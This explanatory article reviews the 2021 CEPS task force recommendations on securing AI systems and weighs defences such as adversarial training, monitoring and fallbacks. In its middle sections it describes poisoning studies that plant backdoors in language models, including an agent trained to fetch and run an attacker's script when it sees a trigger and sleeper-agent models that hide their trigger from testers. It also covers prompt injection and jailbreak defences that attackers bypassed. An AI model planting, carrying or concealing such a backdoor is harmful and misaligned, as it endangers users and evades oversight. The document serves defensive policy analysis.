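# Lorenzo Pupillo's recommendations for securing AI systems against attack and failure

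## Who made the recommendations, and what attacks were they meant to stop?

Lorenzo Pupillo is an Italian economist who heads the cybersecurity programme at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. From autumn 2019 to March 2021 he coordinated a CEPS task force on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. Its final report, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021), came out on 28 May 2021, five weeks after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. It contains 17 recommendations for EU institutions, member states, companies and researchers. Numbers 1 to 11 come under "AI for cybersecurity", which mostly means using AI to defend computer networks. Numbers 12 to 17 come under "cybersecurity for AI", which means protecting AI systems themselves from people who want to make them fail. Four of the first eleven (on public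 procurement, reliability, certification and the publication of research) also bear on securing AI.

### The task force and its authors

Pupillo came to the subject from telecommunications. His CEPS staff profile, *Lorenzo Pupillo*, lists a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania, a post at AT&T Bell Laboratories and a long career at Telecom Italia, where he developed the company's public policy on the internet and cybersecurity. According to Columbia Business School's biography, *Lorenzo Pupillo*, he has also contributed to impact assessments for two EU cybersecurity laws, the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act.

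Half of the task force's 34 members were companies or trade bodies, including Microsoft, Huawei, SAP, Visa and several firms that sell security products. The others were eight EU institutions, two other international bodies, five universities and think tanks, and two civil society organisations. The group's web page, CEPS's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, lists four meetings between September 2019 and January 2020. The third, on 5 December 2019, dealt with the security of AI systems. After the pandemic began, the members continued their work online.

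Apostolos Malatras represented ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as an observer on the task force. He also co-edited the agency's survey of threats to AI, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020). The survey divides the field into three categories, one of which is malicious use of AI, while the task force uses two and includes malicious use in the first. Nineta Polemi also took part in both projects, so the similarity between the two documents is unsurprising.

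Pupillo and three fellow rapporteurs (Stefano Fantin, Afonso Ferreira and Carolina Polito) put the report together, but many passages come from other contributors. Mariarosaria Taddeo of Oxford wrote the section arguing for reliable AI over trustworthy AI, and Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin wrote the one on the dangers of treating AI as human-like. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, contributed the section on AI that acts in the physical world. David Clark of MIT wrote about insecure networks, and Microsoft's team wrote about standards. The account of attacks relies on Marcus Comiter of Harvard's Belfer Center, a guest speaker, and the threat model relies on another guest, Martin Dion of Kudelski.

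### What counts as an attack

Pupillo and colleagues define an attack on an AI system as its "purposeful manipulation to cause it to malfunction", which need not involve breaking into a computer. Their example, taken from a group of French security experts, is a contact-tracing app that warns people if their phone has been near that of someone who later reports an infection. A rival who wants to keep a footballer from playing could leave a phone beside the player's and then report an infection. The player would go into quarantine even though the app had worked as its programmers intended.

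The definition is so wide that it covers puncturing the tyres of a smart ambulance. It is also too narrow, because it excludes copying a model or extracting its training data, neither of which makes anything malfunction. The task force treats both as attacks elsewhere in the same report.

How much an attacker can do depends on how the system came by its behaviour, and here the task force separates three kinds:

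- Rule-based systems follow instructions that programmers wrote out. They never train on data.
- Static machine learning systems get their weights (the numbers that turn an input into an output) from training data before release, and keep them fixed afterwards.
- Evolving machine learning systems go on adjusting their weights in use.

Every attack on a rule-based system also works on the other two types. Attackers can also corrupt the training data of those two, which a rule-based system doesn't have, but strangers can retrain only an evolving system after release. F-Secure's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post offensive messages in 2016 and that Microsoft withdrew within a day. Nobody can fully test an evolving system either, because its response to an input can depend on what came before, so a tester would have to try every input in every order.

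Ordinary security practice assumes that engineers can repair a vulnerability once they know about it. In conventional software, the mistake is usually in particular lines of code, and a patch replaces them. But when a model learns a flaw from data, training spreads the flaw across the weights along with everything else the model learned, and the code that runs the model may contain no error. The developer has to find the bad data and train the model again, or accept the flaw.

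The task force concludes that software patches cannot mitigate such attacks. Its members soften this elsewhere, granting that developers can "ideally" patch AI systems like any other system and that better algorithms would avert several attacks. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that no edit to the program removes a fault introduced by the training data.

An AI system that acts on what its cameras, microphones and sensors pick up can be manipulated by what someone puts in front of them. The task force therefore counts the physical environment as part of the attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker can get at a system. Clark's section describes a man who, without breaking into any system, led Google Maps to infer a traffic jam by pulling a wagon holding 99 phones slowly down a street. Encryption offers little help against this kind of attack because it protects data in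 transit but doesn't ensure that the data was accurate when sent.

### How the attacks work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a properly working model gives a wrong answer. The task force also calls this an input attack. Its examples include a five-centimetre piece of white tape that could make a model mistake a stop sign for a green light, a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier identified as a rifle, and sounds too high for human ears that a voice assistant's microphone still picks up. The task force also cites a classification by Gilmer and colleagues (2018) that ranges from alterations no person could detect to inputs with no constraints. An attacker who has the model can compute the alteration, and many companies publish their models. For an attacker who doesn't have the model, access to its outputs or training data can be enough.

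An invented example shows why changes too small to notice can matter so much. Take a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, say the pixels of a small grey image, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Suppose the weights average 0.01 in absolute value and the image scores +0.6. The attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each of these changes pushes the score down, by 0.0001 on average, and there are 10,000 of them:

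$$0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

The score drops from +0.6 to −0.4 and the answer flips, although no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range. Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, because the increases and decreases in the score would mostly cancel. (If every weight is 0.01 in absolute value, random noise typically shifts the score by about 0.01, a hundred times less.) The attack works because many tiny changes all shift the score in the same direction, and the effect grows with the number of inputs. Deep neural networks are not linear, but F-Secure's section describes something similar in them: very complicated curve fitting in a space with so many dimensions that the categories often lie close together.

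Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker slips false records into the dataset or stages the events it will record, and the model learns the error. The task force cites Jagielski and colleagues (2018), who found that adding 8% erroneous data to a drug dosage system changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. It might then mistake a No Entry sign for an Ahead Only sign. Ordinary testing will usually miss a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger.

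Two further attacks steal information from the model without changing its behaviour. An attacker can copy a model by sending it many queries and studying the answers, or by measuring the power a chip draws while running it. The copy has commercial value and lets the attacker test adversarial examples in private. An attacker can also use queries to extract training data, either to reconstruct hidden features of the data or just to learn whether a particular record was in the training set. If the set consists of patients with one disease, a person's presence in it reveals their diagnosis.

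Dion's threat model sorts the dangers by where they strike, in five layers:

- Infrastructure: the hardware, including specialised AI chips, whose security the task force considers "broadly overlooked".
- Data: whatever the system learns from, which may be irrelevant, biased or corrupt.
- Model: the trained weights and the behaviour they produce.
- Algorithm: design choices such as the depth of the network or the learning rate.
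- Operation: the deployed system with its live inputs and physical parts, which can fail faster than people can notice.

The model layer uses four classes of attack taken from SHERPA, an EU research project: confidentiality, integrity, availability and replication. Evasion, in which an adversarial example gets past a classifier, is classed as an availability attack on the grounds that the model is no longer available to give a correct verdict. This can mislead readers who compare taxonomies, because evasion is usually called an integrity attack, since the system keeps running but returns a wrong answer. "Availability" usually refers only to attacks that slow a system down or knock it out.

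### How much poisoned data a language model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows, at least for a simple backdoor. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data. That made large language models look fairly safe from outside poisoning, because a fixed share of a growing corpus soon becomes an impractical amount of text.

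The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a snippet of normal text, a trigger phrase and then random words, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The team also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training, while varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the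 data.

It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, though. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the 250-document result does not by itself prove that an attacker could plant a complex behavior, such as stealing data, in a frontier model.

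Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then trained each model further on clean data to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor, which was meant to make the agent download and run a script of the attacker's choosing, survived this further training. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string planted in text the agent read, the figure was 10.5%. Larger models were more vulnerable (13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for the file path, from smallest to largest). The poisoned models did as well as clean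 ones on ordinary tasks.

The poison gave the 92.7% when documents stated the rule as a plain fact, for example in a note about a software change, but only 3.2% when fake conversations acted the rule out.

These results do not show that 250 documents can hijack an agent, because 0.1% of the corpus is roughly half a million documents by the paper's ratios. In single runs with the rare string, 2,500 documents still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% at the full 0.1%. That lower rate may still be enough for an attacker who needs only one success among many users. All the models saw the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether this kind of behaviour depends on the number of documents or their share of the corpus.

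### What the 2021 account lacked

The task force discussed GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, as a source of convincing fake text. It did not foresee the attack now called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an AI agent that reads the text carries them out. The attacker needs neither access to the training data nor carefully computed noise. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

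The rare-string trigger that Hu and colleagues tested reaches the model the same way. They placed it in material such as a ticket excerpt, a chat message or a log file attached to a harmless task. The string has an effect only if the model already has the backdoor, whereas plain prompt injection relies on the wording itself to change the model's behavior.

The task force's definition of an attack covers this well enough, and its operational layer includes a warning about unfiltered input. Its three kinds of system fit less well, because an agent with fixed weights is a static system but can pick up new behaviour from the next page it reads. The harm also differs. Most of the task force's cases end in a wrong label or number, while a hijacked agent can delete files or send them to a stranger. Hu and colleagues also point to earlier work on poisoning an agent's long-term memory and the documents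 it retrieves. This poisoning happens after training, so inspecting the training data would not reveal it.

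## Why did the task force ask for reliable AI, and do its technical measures work?

Inspecting an AI system before release cannot reveal an instruction that someone later hides in an email, and ordinary tests usually miss a backdoor. Taddeo's contribution to the task force starts from this kind of difficulty. She argued that standards and certificates should aim to make AI reliable, meaning dependable under continuing supervision, and should stop trying to make people trust it. Recommendation 4 adopts her conclusion and lists three practices for applying it. The conclusion and the practices both come from Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi's *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019), which covers only AI used to defend computer networks.

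### The argument against trust

The argument depends on four words that people often use interchangeably:

- Robustness: the system keeps behaving as expected when an attack disturbs its inputs or its model.
- Trust: someone hands over a task without controlling or supervising how it is done.
- Trustworthiness: a forecast, based on past behaviour, of how likely the system is to behave as expected, together with a measure of the damage if it doesn't.
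- Reliability: the system can do the job, but the risk of surprises is too high to leave it unwatched, so someone keeps control and can stop it.

Other writers divide these concepts differently. GCSP (2022), a security policy centre in Geneva, defines robustness as reliable operation across a range of conditions, including attacks, which merges two of the four.

Taddeo argues that trust in AI is unjustified because nobody can assess whether a system is trustworthy. Establishing that a system is robust would require testing every possible disturbance and measuring how far the output strays, and there are far too many to test. Trustworthiness is also partly a forecast from past behaviour, which does not predict the response to a new attack and may conceal a dormant backdoor. Taddeo accepts that companies may still delegate tasks to AI, but says they should keep some control over how it performs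 them.

She is right about the numbers. If each pixel in a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3^784 possible variants, or about 10^374. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

But a proof can cover all the variants without trying any of them. The linear classifier in the earlier example gave a stop sign a score of +0.6, using 10,000 weights that averaged 0.01 in absolute value. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the score can fall by at most

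$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \varepsilon = 100\,\varepsilon$$

so it stays above zero whenever ε is less than 0.006. No alteration within that limit can flip the answer.

A similar but much messier calculation is possible for deep networks. A verification program works out, layer by layer, the range of values that the altered images could produce. If the correct label scores highest throughout the final range, none of those alterations can change the answer. Horizons' *Testing artificial intelligence* (2019) describes DeepPoly, a system from ETH Zurich, as a response to the impossibility of testing every deviation. According to the World Economic Forum (2019), MIT researchers used another mathematical method to find that slight changes could make a digit classifier misread about 4% of test images. Their result is a measurement of robustness, which Taddeo treats as unachievable.

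But the proof covers only particular images and one kind of small change. It doesn't cover a piece of tape on a stop sign, which changes a few pixels a lot. Battista Biggio (2023), who co-wrote one of the early papers on evasion attacks, told Italy's Chamber of Deputies that certification works only in limited cases. He added in his slides that, after more than ten years of research, people can build robust models only under simplified scenarios that don't suit real applications.

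Robustness also has a logical limit that more computing power would not remove. Suppose a model must keep its answer whenever any realistic image changes by less than some fixed amount. Suppose also that a handwritten 2 can be turned into a 3 through a chain of realistic images, each within that amount of the one before. If the model calls the first image a 2, it must call the next one a 2, and so on until it calls the 3 a 2 as well. A model that met the requirement everywhere could therefore never change its answer. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves this and a more general version that does not need the chain of images. He thinks a probabilistic definition of robustness is the most promising solution. For a standard, that would mean setting a tolerable failure rate for a stated kind of change instead of requiring robustness everywhere.

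The impossibility of testing every input isn't enough to show that an AI system's trustworthiness can't be assessed, since nobody can test every input to a large conventional program either, and engineers still certify aircraft software. Attackers make a bigger difference, because a model that fails on one input in a million is excellent if inputs arrive at random but much less so if someone is searching for that input. The claim that trustworthiness cannot be assessed is therefore too strong. A weaker claim, that nobody can assess it well enough to leave the system unsupervised, is easier to defend and is enough to support recommendation 4.

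### The case for keeping "trustworthy"

EU policy already used "trustworthy", the word Taddeo wanted to drop. In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published guidelines under which trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. Human oversight is one of the group's seven requirements, so a trustworthy system in the EU's sense is one that people supervise. That is roughly what Taddeo calls a reliable system, so much of the disagreement is about vocabulary.

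Sixteen months before its final report, the task force was itself using the EU's vocabulary and trying to improve a checklist for trustworthy AI. In January 2020 Pupillo, Ferreira and Fantin (2020), in *CEPS Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, evaluated the pilot version of the expert group's checklist, whose 131 items were meant to guide designers and developers. They considered whether the items referred to existing law or only to moral principles, and whether they treated attacks on AI as fundamentally different from traditional cyberattacks. They also asked how well the items suited different levels of risk, whether developers and small firms could easily apply them, and whether they would obstruct industry. None of these criteria concerned the word "trustworthy".

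Task force members presented the evaluation to Commission officials on 22 January 2020. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, reported an extremely positive response from Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, but the group had contributed to the evaluation, so its account may not be neutral. The expert group published its final checklist that July. Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* noted that companies didn't have to use the checklist and could add or ignore elements as they saw fit.

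"Trustworthy" also covers things that "reliable" leaves out. For example, a recruitment system can be reliable and still discriminate against women. Taddeo concedes something close to this, writing that equating trustworthiness with reliability takes the virtue out of being trustworthy.

The best reason to avoid the word "trustworthy" is its effect on the people who supervise AI systems. Pupillo and colleagues describe a "half-automation problem": when a system does most of a task, its operator starts to rely on it as if it did the whole task. Drivers of semi-autonomous cars, for example, let their attention wander even though the rules require them to watch the road. A certificate that encourages trust could make this worse. Still, a standard's requirements matter more than its title, and the EU has kept the term. The European Defence Agency (2025) also uses it for testing, under the heading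 "AI Trustworthy Engineering Lifecycle".

### In-house development

The first practice in recommendation 4 is for companies to develop their models and test their data in-house. A breach of a commercial cloud service for building AI can expose both the model and its training data. Taddeo and colleagues expect working in-house to prevent many attacks that depend on internet connections, though they accept that it would not stop every attack.

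This is good advice for a bank that trains a fraud detector on its own transactions, but it is much harder to follow when someone else trained the original model. Few organisations can afford to train a large language model from scratch, so most adapt a pretrained one. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in the pretraining data of their command-running agents, and it survived further training on clean data, so a company could curate its own data perfectly and still inherit such a flaw. The source of the data matters more than where the model is trained, because even a model trained from scratch could be compromised if its text came from the open web, where an attacker may need only a few hundred documents to plant a simple backdoor.

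Cost is the other obstacle. Taddeo and colleagues wrote that their three requirements might be too expensive for average commercial products, and that smaller firms might adopt them only in part. They wanted full compliance for national security and defence. Recommendation 4, as worded, is not limited to those fields, although the task force does single out critical infrastructure when it explains in-house development.

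### Adversarial training

Recommendation 4 also calls for "adversarial training between AI systems". In the usual form, a program takes a batch of training images and searches for the small alteration to each that most increases the model's error. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images, and repeats the cycle with fresh alterations, because the old ones no longer fool the model so well. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that achieve

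$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where x is an image, y its correct label, δ an alteration that changes no pixel value by more than ε, and L the size of the error. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move and the outer minimum is the defender's reply. The search makes training several times more expensive.

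Adversarial training works, up to a point. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) used it to train a very large model on CIFAR-10, a standard test of small colour pictures in ten categories. The model labelled about 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, and about 74% when an attacker could shift every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Models trained in the ordinary way score close to 100% on unaltered pictures but can fall to almost zero under the same attack. Adversarial training therefore makes models much more resistant while lowering their ordinary accuracy by a few points, but this model still mislabelled about a quarter of the attacked pictures on an easy task.

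The trained system also resists mainly the kind of change used in its training. Taddeo and colleagues wrote that the method's effectiveness depends on how refined the simulated attacker is, and they wanted standards to set a minimum level of refinement. The task force included this point and asked for suitable metrics. Without these requirements, a company could train against a weak attacker and claim to have complied.

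Backdoors are a separate problem. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave language models a backdoor, then tried to remove it with adversarial training. The training could instead teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, hiding the unwanted behaviour from testers.

### The clone system

Recommendation 4 proposes monitoring a released system by comparing it with a clone. Taddeo and colleagues describe the clone as the same system running in controlled conditions, not a simulation. The provider regularly subjects the clone to simulated attacks to establish a baseline, then continuously compares the deployed system with that baseline. Any divergence above a set threshold raises an alert. They suggest the threshold could be zero for a system developed in-house and adversarially trained.

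Whether this comparison works depends on what has gone wrong. Taddeo and colleagues mention specially made glasses that cause a face recognition system to misidentify the wearer, and imagine an intruder using them to enter a building. If the camera image goes to both the deployed model and its clone, they make the same mistake because their weights are identical, so the divergence is zero and the door opens. If the image goes only to the deployed model, the clone produces no answer to compare. A backdoor planted before the model was copied would also be in both.

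A clone can reveal changes to the original. If someone tampers with the deployed weights, or if an evolving system drifts because users feed it bad material, the two will start to answer the same questions differently. For a static model, it is easier to catch altered weights by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file with a stored one. The clone is more useful for an evolving system, but a zero threshold makes least sense there, since legitimate learning also causes divergence.

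Taddeo's main safeguard after release is to look for divergence, but one of her reasons for distrusting AI is that a skilful attack may cause a divergence too small to notice.

A more generous reading is that the provider's staff learn from the simulated attacks how to recognise a real one in the deployed system. In that case the clone is a way to build an attack detector, and is only as useful as that detector.

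### Randomisation, noise prevention, distillation and ensembles

Recommendation 15 is mostly about keeping records, but its last item lists randomisation, noise prevention, defensive distillation and ensemble learning as techniques for "enhancing AI reliability and reproducibility". The task force does not explain them or say what evidence it had for them. By May 2021, defences of all four kinds had performed poorly in tests against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attack around it.

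Defensive distillation trains one network and then uses its graded answers (90% cat, 8% dog and so on) to train a second. The second network's output barely changes when the input changes slightly, so an attacker has trouble telling which changes would fool it. In early tests, distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) introduced stronger attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation. The technique had made the network's weaknesses harder to find but had not reduced them. The paper was public more than four years before the task force recommended distillation.

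Randomisation introduces chance into the network or its input, so an attacker can't predict exactly what the model will compute. Noise prevention presumably means removing suspicious disturbances from the input. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference, including some of both types. Seven relied on obscuring the model's weak directions, much as distillation does. They defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

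An ensemble combines several models in the hope that an input that fools one will not fool the rest. Warren He and colleagues (2017) found that combining weak defences did not produce a strong one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they tried, some of which used ensembles.

In fairness to the task force, the item is about reliability and reproducibility and does not mention attacks. Ensembles reduce accidental errors, and filtering helps with images from a dirty lens. Randomisation is an odd choice for reproducibility, though, because running the same input again may give a different answer unless someone has recorded the random numbers.

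Randomisation has one sound use in security. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) ran a classifier on many noisy copies of the same image, took the most common answer, and used its lead over the others to calculate how large a change to the image the answer could withstand. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could certify correct answers for 49% of images against small changes. That figure is low, but it holds against any attack that keeps its changes within the certified size.

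Newer defences have done little better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences meant to protect language models from prompt injection and from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero. In an announcement reprinted by Europe Diplomatic Magazine, the US standards agency NIST advises developers to be wary of anyone who claims to have a foolproof defence.

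### Detecting attacks and falling back

If prevention is this unreliable, companies also need to detect when it fails. Recommendation 13 asks them to install mechanisms that detect an attack, or a system working outside its specified limits, and then activate a fallback plan. F-Secure's section, written with evolving systems in the physical world in mind, compares running such a system without careful monitoring to "driving on the highway with your eyes closed" and lists three things to monitor.

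| What to monitor | What F-Secure would check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether they fall within the range seen in training and are consistent | An adversarial example whose pixels all have normal values |
| Internals | How the model's parameters change, and how stable they are | Any attack that leaves the weights alone |
| Outputs | Whether decisions differ from those of the initial system, or show bias | A wrong answer that looks plausible |

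The last column is inferred from how the attacks work and does not come from F-Secure. The checks are better at catching fog, drift and a chatbot that strangers are retraining than at catching a carefully made adversarial example. Comiter, whose work the task force used for its account of attacks, gives the example of a content filter. When an attack on the filter succeeds, the banned material passes through without setting off an alarm.

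A footnote to recommendation 13 records that some members of the task force doubted the technology was mature enough for effective detection. The evidence supported their doubt. In a second paper from 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker could bypass all ten detection methods they examined.

False alarms are a problem even when the attacker isn't adaptive. Suppose a system handles a million inputs a day, ten of which are attacks, and its detector catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which only nine will be real. A fallback plan triggered by every alarm would run almost constantly.

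Pupillo and colleagues also argue that a system that monitors another in real time must itself be sophisticated, because otherwise the company would have used something simple for the original task. The monitor may then be biased or flawed too, and somebody has to monitor it as well.

This overstates the problem, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. In the poisoned drug dosage system, working out the right dose for a patient may take a complicated model, but a fixed rule that blocks anything above the safe maximum takes one line of code, and no poisoned record can alter it. The rule misses wrong doses below the limit, but it fails differently from the model it checks, whereas a second model trained on the same data may fail in the same way.

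When a fault does not need to be detected immediately, the task force suggests either a system that reviews the logs afterwards or human operators who check decisions as the AI makes them. Using human operators means slowing the AI to a pace they can follow. With either option, the fallback plan has to account for what the AI does between the fault and its discovery.

The fallback could be undoing recent updates, returning the model to its initial state or handing control to a person. Handing over control is the hardest to do safely in a moving vehicle. The task force cites simulator studies in which professional truck drivers coped well when they had enough warning and the situation was not critical. With only a few seconds' notice, it considers a driver highly unlikely to keep the car on the road. It calls a kill switch desirable but is unsure whether one is always feasible or who should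 control it. A car in traffic probably needs a fallback it can carry out without the driver, such as slowing down and pulling over, but then an attacker who can trigger the detector can stop the car.

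## What should a developer or deployer do, from first decision to failure?

In recommendation 12, the task force asks everyone involved in developing or deploying an AI system to carry out a suitability test first, because a fallback is easiest to arrange before development begins and sometimes the safest choice is something simpler than AI. Recommendations 14 to 17 cover the later steps, from secure development to the response to an attack.

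### Whether to use AI at all

The test comes from Marcus Comiter, who set it out in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It weighs five factors:

- Value: the economic and social benefit the system would bring.
- Ease of attack: whether an attacker could obtain or rebuild the model or its training data.
- Damage: how likely an attack is, and how much harm it would do.
- Opportunity cost: what people lose if the organisation does not adopt the system.
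- Alternatives: whether something other than AI could do the job at a similar cost.

Ease of attack depends on more than how well a developer guards its data. Comiter gives the example of a military system that recognises enemy aircraft by their radar signatures. Even if the military keeps its dataset perfectly secure, the enemy can record its own aircraft and build a similar one. A social network's filter for extremist content is also easy to attack, but Comiter considers AI suitable there. Nothing else can handle the volume, and a defeated filter leaves the network no worse off than having no filter. (That is only true if the network hasn't cut its human moderators in the meantime.)

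Neither Comiter nor Pupillo and colleagues give a formula. One possible reading is to put everything in money, as in this invented example. A hospital is considering an AI tool that sorts scans by urgency. The tool would bring in €400,000 a year and faces a 5% yearly chance of an attack costing €3 million, so its expected yearly net value is

$$400{,}000 - 0.05 \times 3{,}000{,}000 = 250{,}000$$

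A simpler alternative, such as fixed rules applied to the referring doctor's notes, nets €190,000, which is less than the AI tool. But if the supplier used public training data and this raises the chance of an attack to 10%, the tool nets only €100,000 and the alternative is better. The two options break even at 7%. Nobody can estimate the chance of such an attack to within two percentage points, so the hospital should treat the first result as close.

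A deployer who weighs both value and opportunity cost can count the same benefit twice. The €400,000 the hospital gains by adopting the tool is the same €400,000 it forgoes by rejecting it. Counting it twice would raise the riskier version of the tool from €100,000 to €500,000 and reverse the decision.

Comiter's scale runs from full autonomy, through various degrees of human oversight, to no AI, so a deployer can choose an option in between. Suppose the hospital pays a radiologist €80,000 a year to check every scan that the tool marks as routine, and this cuts the damage from an attack to €1 million. Even with a 10% chance of attack, the tool now nets €220,000, which is better than the alternative.

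Some members of the task force objected that companies are adopting AI so fast that a test for every system would stifle innovation. The recommendation is limited to "promoting" the test, although the body of the report suggests that it could be mandatory. Pupillo and colleagues also argue that many firms adopt AI for reputation or competitive advantage without properly considering equally good alternatives. If the test stops some of those projects, that isn't necessarily a loss. In a Belfer Center paper, Comiter proposes a compromise in which regulators would concentrate on the most dangerous uses and treat a company more leniently after an attack if it had run the test in good faith. He would also apply the test to systems already in use and take some of them offline.

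### From idea to deployment

Recommendation 14 is that AI systems follow a secure development life cycle. A conventional program keeps meeting its requirements as long as they stay the same, but a model can get worse without anyone modifying it because the data it receives has changed, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Security checks therefore have to continue after release. The task force divides the work before release into six stages. The right-hand column below continues the invented hospital example.

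| Stage | Main check | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | How much the system may do on its own, and how someone could misuse it | The tool orders the queue but does not diagnose |
| Planning | What monitoring it needs, and how much security and privacy risk is acceptable | Radiologists report scans that the tool ranked badly |
| Design | Where an attacker could get in, and how staff can stop the system | The tool accepts images only from the hospital's own scanners |
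| Build | Whether the training data is sound and the logs and kill switch work | The supplier keeps every version of the model |
| Test | The task force gives no checklist | The supplier tries altered scans and unfamiliar scanners |
| Deployment | Whether the controls work in the live setting and an incident plan exists | Staff rehearse a day without the tool |

It is strange that the checklist is missing, although the test records in recommendation 15 partly make up for it. The most useful rule comes at the ideation stage, where the task force warns organisations not to change a system's autonomy later without reassessing the risk. If the hospital starts sending patients home because the tool classified their scans as routine, its €3 million estimate of the damage no longer holds.

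Comiter recommends that developers ask at the build stage whether an adversary could have influenced what the training data records, or known that it was being collected. He also recommends asking who prepared the data, what errors it might contain and which cases are missing. Depending on the answers, developers might remove suspect records, prepare the data again or collect more.

### What to record

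In her section of the task force report, Bryson writes that AI developers often fall behind ordinary software practice. Some don't even record the parameters that produced their main results. She suspects that people who see a system as intelligent expect it to learn for itself and forget that the learning process is engineering. People choose the neural network, its data, its settings and the tests it has to pass. An auditor can check all of those choices if someone wrote them down, even though nobody can say what each weight in the network means.

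Recommendation 15 lists the records to keep. A change log shows who changed what, when and why, and lets developers undo a change. Another team can use the model parameters, data and training procedure to repeat the training and compare the results. The task force would also keep the test suites, so that the company or an outsider can rerun them after each retraining. In an April 2021 commentary, Pupillo and colleagues limited the change logs to code that is not open source, on the grounds that the information is otherwise unavailable. Open-source projects usually publish such logs already.

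The remaining records are pedigrees for software libraries and datasets. A developer can secure a pedigree with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint. Suppose the hospital's supplier has a pedigree showing that 200,000 training scans came from four clinics and that a contractor relabelled 3,000 of them in March. If the fingerprint no longer matches, someone has altered the data since. If the supplier learns that the contractor was careless, it knows which 3,000 labels to check.

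A pedigree is better for tracing a known fault than for discovering one. If a clinic labelled tumours as healthy tissue before the supplier took the first fingerprint, the fingerprint will keep matching as long as the data is unaltered, even though the labels are wrong. Clark makes the same point in his section for the task force, where he separates the integrity of data from its correctness.

### Bills of materials for AI

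The closest current equivalent to a pedigree is a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what went into a product. The practice is well established for ordinary software, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its foreign partners revised the minimum contents in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). For AI, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list in May 2026 that is much more specific than the task force was. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the list covers fingerprints of components, the models a model was derived from, where datasets came from and how sensitive they are, and defences against adversarial attacks and prompt injection.

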